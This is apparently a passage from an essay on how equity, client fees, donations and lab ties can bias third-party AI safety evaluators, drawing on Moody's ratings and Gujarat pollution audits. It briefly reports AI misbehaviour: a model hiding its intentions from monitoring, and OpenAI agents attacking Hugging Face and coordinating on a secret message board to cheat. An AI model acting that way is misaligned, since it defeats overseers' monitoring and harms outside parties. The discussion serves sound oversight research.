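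The effect depended on the job being new. Villagers didn't know what a health promoter did, so they used the pay to guess. A lab researcher already knows what METR does and would learn little about its motives from a higher salary. A job at an unknown safety company is more like BRAC's new position. If the advertisement starts with the equity package, a committed researcher may reasonably conclude that the company is mostly a business. It could lose fewer such researchers by describing the research first and the equity near the end.

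When Zambia's government created the post of community health assistant, Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee varied the recruitment posters across 48 districts. The posters were about serving the community in half the districts and about building a career in the other half. Everyone hired got the same job with the same pay, so any later difference between the two groups' work came from who had applied.

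*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020) reports that the career posters did attract applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but the difference was confined to the weaker candidates. The strongest applicants cared equally about the community whichever poster they had responded to, and the selection panels hired mainly from among them. The assistants recruited through the career posters made 29% more household visits, and the share of underweight children in their areas was 25% lower.

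The Zambia study is probably the best guide for safety organizations, because METR and Apollo also turn down most applicants. If equity brought Apollo 200 extra applications and 190 were from people who only wanted to get rich, Apollo would lose some time interviewing the 190, but the other ten might be excellent. However, the Zambian health assistants' work was easier to measure than an evaluator's. Researchers could count the homes the assistants had visited and weigh the children. An evaluator who is a little too gentle with a lab may write a report that looks as good as any other, and an interview that tests coding and experimental design won't reveal which applicants would do that.

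## When evaluators own shares in a company that labs pay

Third-party evaluators are outside organizations that test a lab's models or review its safety claims. The few labs that might pay for this work also decide who has access to a model before its release. A lab that dislikes a report can therefore withhold both money and access, and employees who own shares in the evaluator bear part of the loss.

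### What a harsh report costs its author

Suppose a safety company sells evaluations to four labs for $5 million a year each. Investors value it at ten times its annual revenue, or $200 million, so an evaluator who owns 0.5% has shares worth $1 million. The evaluator finds that one lab's new model can hide its intentions from the lab's monitoring system, and says so bluntly. The lab doesn't renew its contract. The company loses $5 million of annual revenue and $50 million of value, so the evaluator's shares are worth $250,000 less.

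The loss is ten times the contract because a share price reflects many years of expected business. A nonprofit that lost the same contract would also have $5 million less to spend each year, but nobody there would own a claim on income from later years. Investors don't value young companies by a formula this simple, and losing one of only four customers just before a funding round could reduce the company's value by more than $50 million.

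Everyone else in the office loses money too. A founder with 20% of the company loses $10 million and probably has a say in the final wording of the report and the evaluator's next raise.

An evaluator's report can move the share price far more than an ordinary engineer's effort does. If the company has only a few clients, one paragraph in a report could lower its value by $50 million, an amount few employees could add by working late.

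An evaluator at the same company with a salary of $300,000 and no shares has less to lose. Suppose a harsh report has a 20% chance of making the company lose the contract, the company would then lay off a quarter of its staff, and finding a new job takes six months. The salaried evaluator's expected loss is $7,500 (20% of 25% of $150,000). Adding the $50,000 expected loss on the shares would bring the total to $57,500, nearly eight times as much. The salaried evaluator's real risk may be even smaller, since METR and others are short of people who can do this work.

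That comparison leaves out the evaluator's career. An evaluator who hopes to work at a lab later, for perhaps $1 million a year more, has a financial reason to be gentle with it whether or not they own shares. For an ambitious young evaluator, that may be a stronger incentive than shares.

An evaluator can go easy on a lab without falsifying anything. Barnes wrote in 2025 that the safety arguments METR assesses were becoming more complex and more dependent on the nuances of how labs trained their models. Evaluators have to decide how long to keep trying to get a dangerous behavior out of a model, whether a strange transcript deserves a paragraph or a footnote, and whether to call a result "concerning" in the summary. Honest evaluators could disagree on each of these decisions, and $250,000 might influence an evaluator without their noticing.

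### Whether shares also reward honesty

An evaluator's main product is its credibility, so a company caught giving one client an undeserved good evaluation might lose all the others. On this argument, owning shares gives staff a reason to be strict. *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2013) cites a similar argument about law firms, made by the legal scholars Adams and Matheson in 1998. They said a listed law firm's share price would reflect its reputation, so lawyers who owned its stock would have no incentive to let profit corrupt their advice.

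At the invented company, a harsh report has a 20% chance of costing the evaluator $250,000, an expected loss of $50,000. Suppose exposure of a soft report would destroy the company and with it the evaluator's full $1 million stake. Softening the report is then profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 5%. The founder's stake is 40 times larger, but the threshold is the same because both possible losses grow with the stake. Employer equity therefore strengthens whatever incentive the company already has, which is to be honest if a soft report is likely enough to be exposed and lenient if it isn't.

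For frontier models, the chance that an evaluator's omission will be exposed is hard to guess. Several evaluators often test the same model, so one that misses something obvious may look foolish within weeks. A subtle omission might be discovered only after a serious incident, if at all. By then the lab will have renewed its contract several times, and the evaluator may have sold the shares.

A harsh report may also be less likely to lose the client than the example assumes. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic kept working with METR, which evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release that September. But a lab that invites someone to attack its monitoring system expects them to find vulnerabilities. It might react differently if an evaluator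 reported that it shouldn't release its most profitable model.

### Apollo's rules on conflicts of interest

Apollo tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and since its conversion it has begun to offer shares to the people who do the testing. *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, an Apollo advertisement that closed in October 2025, offered evaluation staff £100,000 to £200,000 and listed no equity. A later advertisement, *Research Scientist/Engineer (Evaluations)*, offers the same salary range plus equity, so Apollo seems to have added shares without cutting the advertised salary. It also names eight people on the evaluations team, few enough that each probably knows which clients matter most.

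Apollo described its rules on conflicts of interest about eight weeks before it announced the conversion. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the company says that it generally asks the organizations it works for to pay fair market value. It lists four rules:

1. Apollo does not accept work if the payment depends on the outcome.
2. Apollo takes no grants or investments, outside its evaluation contracts, from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
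3. Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organization from the evaluation of that organization.
4. Apollo does not accept work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The first rule stops a lab from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the lab can still read this year's report before deciding whether to buy another. Even if the fee for each evaluation is fixed, the value of Apollo's shares depends partly on whether labs keep buying evaluations.

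The recusal rule covers an evaluator who owns stock in OpenAI and is about to test an OpenAI model. As published, it doesn't cover shares in Apollo. Those shares are arguably an indirect financial interest in OpenAI, since they gain from OpenAI's fees. But treating them that way would require Apollo to recuse every evaluator with shares from every paid evaluation, which might leave nobody to do the work. Recusal is useful when only a few people have a conflict of interest, but employer equity gives nearly everyone the same conflict.

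Apollo Research said it was sharing only some details of its internal policy, and it published them before it had shares to offer, so it may have written rules about staff equity since then. Apollo also says it has reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission above other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo is the first to hold the seat. The director could object if Apollo was too lenient with an important client, but might not find out, because a paragraph missing from a technical report is easy to overlook.

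Apollo's monitoring software could either weaken or strengthen the conflict of interest. If thousands of ordinary companies buy it, losing one lab's evaluation contract will hardly affect the value of Apollo's shares. *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post published alongside the conversion, argues that some tools can be profitable and make advanced AI safer, and that the two incentives are aligned enough "at least in some cases". Software that catches misbehaving agents is probably one of those cases, since customers want it to work. But Apollo is looking first for customers at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, which could include the labs it evaluates. A lab that bought both the software and evaluations could withdraw both contracts.

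### Moody's after it became a listed company

The closest evidence on ownership comes from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The borrower usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating. According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), critics say this distorts ratings to the extent that reputational damage and regulatory penalties don't deter the agency enough. The two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

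Moody's was part of the business information company Dun & Bradstreet from 1962 until October 2000, when it became a separate company with its own listed shares. S&P remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill. Borrowers paid both agencies before and after 2000, so the main known difference was that Moody's had changed owners. Kedia and colleagues used this change to test whether the new ownership made Moody's more lenient.

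The study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same new corporate bonds, using 5,722 bonds from 1995 to 1999 and 2,783 from 2001 to 2005. Ratings move in steps called notches, such as the step from A to A+. Before Moody's was listed, it was stricter than S&P by an average of 0.302 notches. Afterwards it was more lenient by 0.286, a shift of 0.588 notches. S&P's ratings showed no sign of having changed, so the shift came from Moody's.

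Moody's gave especially generous ratings to clients who could bring it a lot of business. These included large and frequent bond issuers, and companies that also issued many structured products (securities assembled from mortgages and other loans), which had become a lucrative market for the agencies. An evaluator that also sold monitoring software to a lab would have a similar reason to be lenient. Moody's was also more generous in industries where a third agency, Fitch, competed hardest.

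Kedia and colleagues found little evidence that the higher ratings were more accurate at predicting defaults. The shift also appeared when they compared only 1999 with 2001 and when they used Fitch as the benchmark instead of S&P.

The average effect was modest, since a rating half a notch higher lowered the borrower's interest rate by about 0.13 percentage points. A similar bias would matter more for a lab whose model was close to a danger threshold, where a slightly more favorable evaluation could decide whether the lab had to add safeguards before release.

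It's harder to say how much of the shift came from shares held by staff. Top executives came to own much more stock, with the chief executive's holding rising from 178,266 shares to 396,303 in two years. But stock options don't seem to have become a much larger part of pay. Annual option grants were 2.2% of all shares at Dun & Bradstreet in 1999 and 2.4% at Moody's in 2002. The shares' value clearly came to depend on Moody's alone, whereas before 2000 it had depended on all of Dun & Bradstreet's businesses. The value of an evaluator's shares in a small safety company would likewise depend on that company's business alone.

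Managers could also use shares to reward leniency. Mark Froeba, a former Moody's employee, testified to the official inquiry into the financial crisis that cooperative analysts got more promotions, bigger bonuses and better grants of options and stock than uncooperative ones. An analyst might therefore have given in to please a manager, without thinking about the share price. Equity was only one of these rewards, and a nonprofit can also use promotions to reward leniency.

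Moody's chief executive at the time of the inquiry, Raymond McDaniel, denied that the culture had changed. Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single event, and that something else may have affected Moody's more than S&P around 2000. Listed companies also face pressures that a private safety company doesn't, such as quarterly earnings targets. So the study is fairly good evidence that ownership can affect judgments when clients already pay, but weaker evidence about the effect of options on 0.5% of a startup.

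The Moody's case also weakens the argument about reputation. Moody's had been known for its integrity, and a 1994 trade magazine article called "Why Everyone Hates Moody's" described its culture as wary of getting too close to issuers. Its shareholders had good reason to protect that reputation. Kedia and colleagues give two reasons why this may not have been enough. Revenue is easy to measure every quarter, while a rating can take years to prove wrong. Regulations also let banks and insurers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so borrowers needed good ratings from the approved agencies even if investors had stopped trusting those agencies. If a law required every lab to get a report from an approved evaluator, labs might likewise value the approval more than the evaluator's reputation.

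Outside investors can also create a conflict. From 2001 to 2010, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P or Fitch did to bonds from companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. Apollo's second rule, as published, prevents a lab from buying part of Apollo but doesn't address an investor who owns part of both.

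### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Moody's changed owners while its clients kept paying. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did roughly the reverse, changing who chose and paid the auditors but not who owned the audit firms. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator on 473 industrial plants. The law required each plant to hire a private firm to measure its pollution three times a year.

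The existing rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports. But the plants chose their auditors and paid them an average of about $480, less than it cost to take the measurements properly, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

Duflo and colleagues sent independent technicians to repeat the auditors' measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported 7% of plants as over the limit, but 59% of the technicians' readings were over it. Most of the auditors' figures for that pollutant were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

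About half the plants, chosen at random, got a different system for two years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat rate of about $900 from a central fund. Technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

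Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. The dirtiest plants improved most.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported higher pollution at plants that didn't choose and pay them, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest auditors. They were much more impartial when the incentives changed, although some psychologists have suggested that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

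Duflo and colleagues introduced the central fund, the surprise checks and the higher fee together, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from each. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The results show that private firms with owners can report much more honestly without becoming charities, but they don't show that ownership is harmless, because nobody varied it.

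The surprise checks would be hard to copy in AI safety. A technician can return to a factory ten days later and measure the same chimney. A second team could rerun some tests of a model if the lab allowed it, but it would be harder to tell whether the first team had too easily accepted the lab's argument that the model was safe.

The two studies suggest that client payment is the first problem to worry about, and that ownership can make it worse. We can't tell how much worse, because half a notch on a bond rating can't be compared with an 80% fall in false reports. Apollo already asked labs for market rates while it was a nonprofit project, so it had the problem of client payment before it became a company and added the problem of ownership. A safety company whose customers were governments or insurers could grant its evaluators shares without giving them this reason to please the labs.

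### Labs' power over nonprofits

METR's staff have no shares, and METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it still depends on their cooperation for some of its work. METR lists eight tests and reviews of particular companies' models, risk reports or monitoring systems between March and early November 2026, six concerning Anthropic and two concerning OpenAI. Four of the eight tested either an unreleased model or a lab's internal monitoring, which METR couldn't have done without the lab's help.

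METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the effects of this dependence with unusual openness. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR accepted no fee but used about $400,000 of free model credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the basic scope and terms of the work, and it limited how many excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning METR could publish. After receiving OpenAI's comments, METR edited the report's emphasis and tone, among other things.

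METR says in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. It worried that a bad experience might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, and says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in the drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its main claims and conclusions. The report is unflattering to OpenAI, describing more than 1,000 agents using a secret message board, many of them to work out how to cheat. Nobody at METR stood to lose $250,000, as the evaluator in the invented example did. But METR had the same kind of discretion over wording, and it admits that a lab's possible reaction influenced how it used that discretion.

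The free credits are probably a smaller problem than METR's reliance on labs for permission to see unreleased models, which it can't buy. Staff can't keep the credits for themselves, and METR could have paid for them, since $400,000 is less than 1% of the $71 million in new commitments it announced that August. In 2025, Barnes named free model access as one reason METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

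Some critics think dependence on access makes the idea of independent evaluation misleading. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, reports that unnamed insiders are afraid to criticize AI companies publicly because they might lose access to the models. It also criticizes evaluators and labs for hiring from the same circle. The account isn't neutral, since its author wants donors to fund campaigns for a ban on superintelligence instead of evaluations, and suggests ControlAI. One commenter replied that regulators and banks also exchange staff, because expertise is rare, but thought the fear of losing access was a much better criticism.

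Commitment to the mission might even strengthen the fear of losing a client. A METR researcher who believes that outside scrutiny could prevent a catastrophe has a selfless reason to soften a sentence to keep access to the next model. Apollo's evaluators have the same reason, and a financial one because they own shares. An evaluator who has both motives, and would lose a quarter of a million dollars if the client left, may find it hard to tell which one is influencing their judgment.

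Donors can also bias an evaluator, though often in the opposite direction. Donors who want to reduce the risks from AI may find an alarming result more interesting than a reassuring one, and an evaluator that kept finding nothing might struggle to get its next grant. METR is somewhat protected because it has more than a dozen funders, including foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, so it can risk disappointing one of them. A nonprofit that got most of its money from a single donor would be nearly as dependent as a company with one large customer.

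## When people who judge a lab own shares in it

Adam Scholl's 2024 essay on paying risk evaluators is about the labs' own employees. Nearly all of them, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release, get much of their pay in shares. Those shares would probably fall in value if the lab stopped building and releasing models, so almost everyone whose job is to warn about risks would lose a lot of money by doing it. Scholl called this an extreme conflict of interest and asked labs to pay risk evaluators in cash.

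The sums have grown since then. Suppose an evaluator at a lab holds $10 million of its shares, roughly what the median Anthropic employee has on paper. The evaluator warns that the next model is too dangerous to release, the lab delays it for several months, and the share price falls by 10%. The evaluator loses $1 million, four times what the evaluator at the hypothetical safety company lost when a client left. Every colleague with shares loses money too, including the managers who decide on promotions.

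Cash pay would remove that loss, though the lab could still end the evaluator's job.

### Objections to paying evaluators in cash

Scholl's proposal would replace shares with cash only for the people who judge risk. At Anthropic's average of about $830,000 a year in stock, doing this for 100 evaluators would cost $83 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of its revenue at the current rate. A lab could raise that money by selling shares to investors, as Kaufman suggested for startups. Some readers of the essay objected to the cost, and one calculated that a lab would need an extra $600 million a year in cash, but that figure was for replacing the shares of a thousand mid-level engineers and researchers.

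It's harder to say who counts as a risk evaluator. Scholl thought the most obvious people were the company's leaders, its safety staff and its red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses. The leaders are the difficult case, because even if the testing team is paid in cash and writes an unbiased report, a chief executive with billions of dollars in shares will be biased when reading it. One commenter would have preferred that no technical or policy employee had a stake in the profits, but wasn't sure the labs could afford it.

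A narrow definition also has practical problems. An engineer who moves into evaluation brings shares from the old job, so the conflict remains until the engineer sells them, even if the new job pays only cash. If most of the shares haven't vested, the engineer has to give them up or stay out of evaluation.

Another commenter favored paying evaluators in cash but gave what they thought was the strongest objection. When an evaluator with shares recommends an expensive delay, colleagues can see that the evaluator is losing money too, and may take the warning more seriously. They may also trust someone on the same pay package more than someone who seems to belong to a rival "AI safety" tribe. Someone replied that this was backwards, because a lab should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, and the evaluator's loyalty shouldn't matter. The commenter agreed but didn't expect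 labs to work that way. Cash should help if evaluators are failing to raise the alarm, but it may do little if they raise it and their leaders ignore them.

Evaluators might also end up earning less than their colleagues. An evaluator who took cash instead of stock from Anthropic in September 2025 would have missed a roughly eightfold gain by the time the company listed. After a gain like that, a lab could have trouble persuading good engineers to move into evaluation.

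### Carlsmith's decision to accept Anthropic equity

Joe Carlsmith had to decide what to do about shares when he left Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he acknowledged that equity could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value.

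The conflict matters a good deal in Carlsmith's case because he thinks the technology Anthropic is building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. An employee who argued for that would be arguing to wipe out much of the value of their own shares.

In a comment on the post, Scholl asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity. Scholl wrote that one of the most basic precautions in such a job is to make sure you won't lose huge sums if you conclude that further training or release is unsafe.

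Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real. He said it could bias what employees believe, and could lead even someone who saw the danger clearly to act in a shareholder's interest instead of the world's. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He wanted it partly for donations, and partly for freedom, security, his own projects, helping his family and perhaps raising children. He planned to accept the equity for now, keep discussing it with colleagues and friends, and perhaps give it up later if his role or his view of the drawbacks changed.

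He was also unsure what the general norm should be. Labs could pay everyone in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash and keep their total pay comparable. If labs do neither, safety staff who refuse their shares would take a very large pay cut. On a $900,000 package that is two-thirds equity, a safety researcher who refused the shares would keep $300,000, while a colleague who makes models more capable would keep the full $900,000. Carlsmith thought such a pay cut would put off people who are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money, and he suspected many strong AI researchers fit that description.

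These are good reasons not to give up shares for nothing, but they aren't reasons to refuse the same value in cash, which would pay for donations and children just as well. Only the lab can offer that exchange, but an employee can come close to it by selling each batch of shares soon after it vests. This has become easier at Anthropic since it listed. Carlsmith expected to start in mid-November 2025, so if his grant has the usual one-year cliff, his first shares vested at about the time of the listing. If he sold them, he would still have a stake through his unvested shares.

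Charitable matching makes the shares harder to give up. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said that the company matches relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter. An early employee with $10 million in shares could therefore donate $5 million and have the company add $15 million. If the employee refused the shares, they would lose $10 million and the charities would lose $20 million.

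### Whether employees would notice the bias

The same Anthropic employee, who holds equity, said it barely affects their decisions. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity. They couldn't recall ever thinking about their shares when they argued inside the company for something commercially costly. They guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affects how a person sees these questions at least ten times as much as equity does.

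Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it. Brockman and Sutskever's 2017 apology supports the reader's point, since they admitted only after the negotiations that equity had influenced them.

The employee is probably right that friends and colleagues influence people more than shares do. But a lab can stop granting shares to its evaluators, while it can't change who their friends are. Another participant thought the influence of friends was a reason both to refuse equity and to have an explicit plan for resisting the views of the people around you.

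The employee's most interesting argument was that many colleagues plan to donate to similar causes, so those causes will benefit from Anthropic's success whether or not any one employee owns shares. The employee estimated that someone who gave up their equity would still have 99% of the altruistic reason to want Anthropic to do well. This is a fair point about donations, but it leaves out the money people keep for themselves. The same altruistic reason also applies to people who have never worked at a lab, including the staff of any nonprofit that hopes for some of those donations.

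One participant in the discussion thought that owning shares might make an employee more persuasive, because colleagues may listen more closely to someone who can say that a delay will hurt their own equity as much as everyone else's. The participant thought this wouldn't work outside the company, where listeners can't easily tell what is in a lab's interest. Many people already believe that labs warn about extinction because it's good for business, so it's better to have no stake when speaking to them. Third-party evaluators write mostly for readers outside the labs, so this argument is a reason for them not to own shares.

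### Former lab staff

Many evaluators used to work at labs, and people who leave a lab normally keep their vested shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, so he has none from that job for a new employer to worry about. Someone who leaves after four years may have shares worth millions of dollars.

Suppose a researcher joins METR on $450,000 a year and keeps $5 million of Anthropic shares. A report that cut Anthropic's share price by 5% would cost the researcher $250,000, more than half a year's pay. Few METR reports would move the price of a $1.5 trillion company that much, but one that led a regulator to block a model might.

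The same researcher might also gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, if customers responded by switching to Claude. Keeping former Anthropic staff away from Anthropic's models therefore doesn't remove the whole conflict.

Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in comments on the forum LessWrong that she had sold all her OpenAI equity to minimize any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. She would have sold sooner, but OpenAI was private and there were only occasional opportunities to sell. OpenAI also didn't let her donate the shares or give them to another employee. While she waited, she made a legally binding pledge in September 2021 to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. The pledge reduced what she personally stood to gain, but until the sale her donations still depended on OpenAI's success.

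When she left OpenAI, Barnes had also signed an agreement not to disparage it. She said that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions, and that it hadn't occurred to her that OpenAI might take back her equity. In her experience, confidentiality agreements did more to keep people quiet, as did a lab's informal ways of making life harder for critics, such as being less keen to collaborate on research. Someone who has sold every share can still face those pressures.

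Former employees of a listed company can sell their shares much more easily, but an evaluator may have to sell before starting work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six now have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. If one of them owned Anthropic shares and discovered a dangerous flaw before the public knew, selling the shares could be illegal insider trading. Keeping them would give the evaluator a reason to hope the flaw was minor.

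### Partners, relatives and friends

An evaluator or adviser who owns no shares in a lab can still have a large stake in it through a spouse. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped lead Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. When Karnofsky announced a move to a policy research institute in 2024, Scholl guessed that Karnofsky was among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development, and asked whether he was doing anything about it.

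Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, replied that his wife didn't plan to sell all her equity. He said the decision was hers, and that selling or donating all the shares could affect how Anthropic was governed because they carried important voting rights. He also thought giving them up would make little difference, because nobody married to a company's president could claim to be impartial about the company, with or without shares. He said his new job gave him no authority over grants, and that his conflict of interest was significant and "isn't going away".

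He had said earlier that his wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge wasn't legally binding. Like Barnes's pledge, that limits what the family would keep, but 20% of a founder's fortune can still be an enormous sum. His argument that selling would make little difference is persuasive for the spouse of a president, who would have strong personal reasons to want the company to succeed anyway. It's less persuasive for an evaluator whose partner is one of Anthropic's several thousand ordinary employees, because that evaluator's conflict of interest may come mostly from the shares.

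METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praised METR's candor but argued that it would probably have to step aside if it followed the rules for financial auditors. An auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. Gyges is right that this standard is stricter than the one AI evaluators follow, but it would be hard to apply in a field with so few experts, many of whom have worked together.

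The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at a lab, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard is too lenient about conflicts involving family, friends and colleagues.

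Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented lab founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organization with money from the lab's first investor. While he is evaluating the lab, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with as much equity as he gave away. Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic who considers such evaluations captured by the industry. But the founder in his example owns no lab shares during the evaluation, so a rule that covered only an evaluator's current shareholdings would miss these conflicts of interest.

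### Donors whose wealth is lab equity

In 2025, when METR was still open to donations from lab employees, it excluded senior decision-makers and said such donations had to stay below 50% of its funding. That limit would still have allowed nearly half of METR's funding to depend on the price of lab stock.

METR has since adopted a much stricter rule and can't accept any donation made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. The words "at the direction of" cover gifts through donor-advised funds, which wealthy donors often use. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, which legally owns the money and makes the grants that the donor recommends. Without those words, a lab employee could have donated shares to such a fund and recommended a grant to METR.

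METR is giving up a lot of potential money. If the holders of Anthropic's $232.5 billion in employee equity gave 1% of it to AI safety, the total would be more than 30 times METR's $71 million in new commitments.

Transluce, another nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, chose differently and accepts donations from lab employees. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the labs themselves and gives no funder editorial control. It may accept payment from labs for evaluations, which it would disclose, but says it hasn't done any paid evaluations yet.

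Transluce deserves credit for publishing these figures, which let readers judge the conflict for themselves but don't reduce it. Transluce would lose about a third of its revenue if Anthropic's employees stopped giving, which could happen because its reports annoyed them or because Anthropic's share price collapsed. On the other hand, lab employees who pay for outside scrutiny of their industry presumably want it to be real, and some may think better of Transluce for a harsh report.

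METR's rule still leaves some indirect connections, because the sentence on its website mentions lab employees but not investors. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first funding round. Tallinn was funding work on AI risk long before Anthropic existed, so it would be unfair to assume his investment explains his giving. Refusing all money from people with a financial stake in a lab would also exclude some of the field's oldest supporters. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Requiring disclosure would be a modest improvement, and it would cost evaluators much less than refusing the money.

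### Labs that own part of a safety company

Anthropic was one of several investors in Goodfire's $50 million round in April 2025. Menlo Ventures, which led the round, is also a large investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is probably small. Goodfire mostly sells tools for understanding models, so it has fewer occasions to judge a lab than METR or Apollo does. The investment would matter more if Goodfire began publishing assessments of Anthropic's models.

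A lab that owns a small share of a startup usually can't tell it what to write. But a startup that expects to raise more money has reason to keep a famous investor happy, since other investors may ask why that investor didn't invest again. The lab might also want to buy the startup one day. A sale could turn employees' options into cash or lab shares, so employees who hope for one have a reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

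A lab that owned an evaluator could also use it against competitors. If Anthropic controlled a company that tested OpenAI's models, Anthropic could gain from a harsh report. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the lab they are evaluating, but according to Bak-Coleman, it doesn't expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Apollo's published policy is stricter on this point because it rules out investment from any organization Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate.

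Nonprofit status prevents only this form of the conflict, because a nonprofit has no shares to sell to a lab. A lab could still offer a donation, but the nonprofit could refuse it.

### Lab shares at nonprofits

In every other case, the employer's legal form makes no difference. A researcher with $5 million in Anthropic shares has the same reason to protect their value whether employed by METR, Apollo or the AI Security Institute.

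Staying a nonprofit may make the problem worse, because people who already got rich from lab equity can most easily accept METR's pay. A researcher who left a lab before their first shares vested, and who wants to buy a house in San Francisco, might need a better offer. If METR hires the rich researcher instead, its lower pay has led to its staff owning more lab equity.

Lab shares are at least easier to sell than shares in a small safety company. Once a lab has gone public, its former employees can generally sell their shares and keep their new jobs, while Apollo's staff may wait years for a chance to sell theirs. Those who keep lab shares can step aside from work on that lab, but a former Anthropic researcher at METR who did so would have missed six of METR's eight recent company reviews.

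The staff of an organization that grants no equity could therefore have more money at stake than the staff of one that does. If a nonprofit hired ten former lab researchers who each held $5 million in lab shares, its staff would have a combined $50 million at stake. Ten evaluators who each owned 0.5% of the hypothetical $200 million safety company would together have $10 million at stake.

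## Ways to pay well and limit the conflict

A safety organization competing for researchers can give shares to some staff and cash to others, limit what the shares can earn, appoint directors to guard the mission, or stay a nonprofit and ask donors for more money. These options differ in how much they help with hiring, which conflict of interest they reduce, and who pays.

| Design | Help with hiring | Conflict it reduces | Who pays |
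|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-only pay for a company's evaluators | Strong, if the cash is close to a lab's total pay | Evaluators' stake in keeping clients | Investors or clients |
| Separate product arm | Keeps shares available to everyone | Dependence on a few lab contracts | Investors |
| Capped returns | Weak if the cap is low | Little, unless the cap is low | Staff and investors, in lost gains |
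| Mission director | Little | None directly, but the director can press for better pay rules | Shareholders, if investors pay less for the shares |
| Donor-funded cash at a nonprofit | Strong | Employer equity and client fees | Donors |
| Retention awards | Moderate | Hope of a job at a lab | Donors |
| Prizes for past work | Weak for each dollar spent | Pressure to please a client now | Donors |
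| Selling lab shares before starting work | Slightly negative | Lab equity | The recruit, mostly in tax |

### Cash for evaluators and shares for other staff

Scholl wanted labs to pay their risk evaluators in cash. A safety company could do the same for the people who test models, while granting options to the engineers who build its products. In the earlier example of a company with four lab clients, a harsh report cost the evaluator an expected $57,500, of which $50,000 came from the shares. Without shares, the expected loss would be $7,500, from the risk of losing a $300,000 job.

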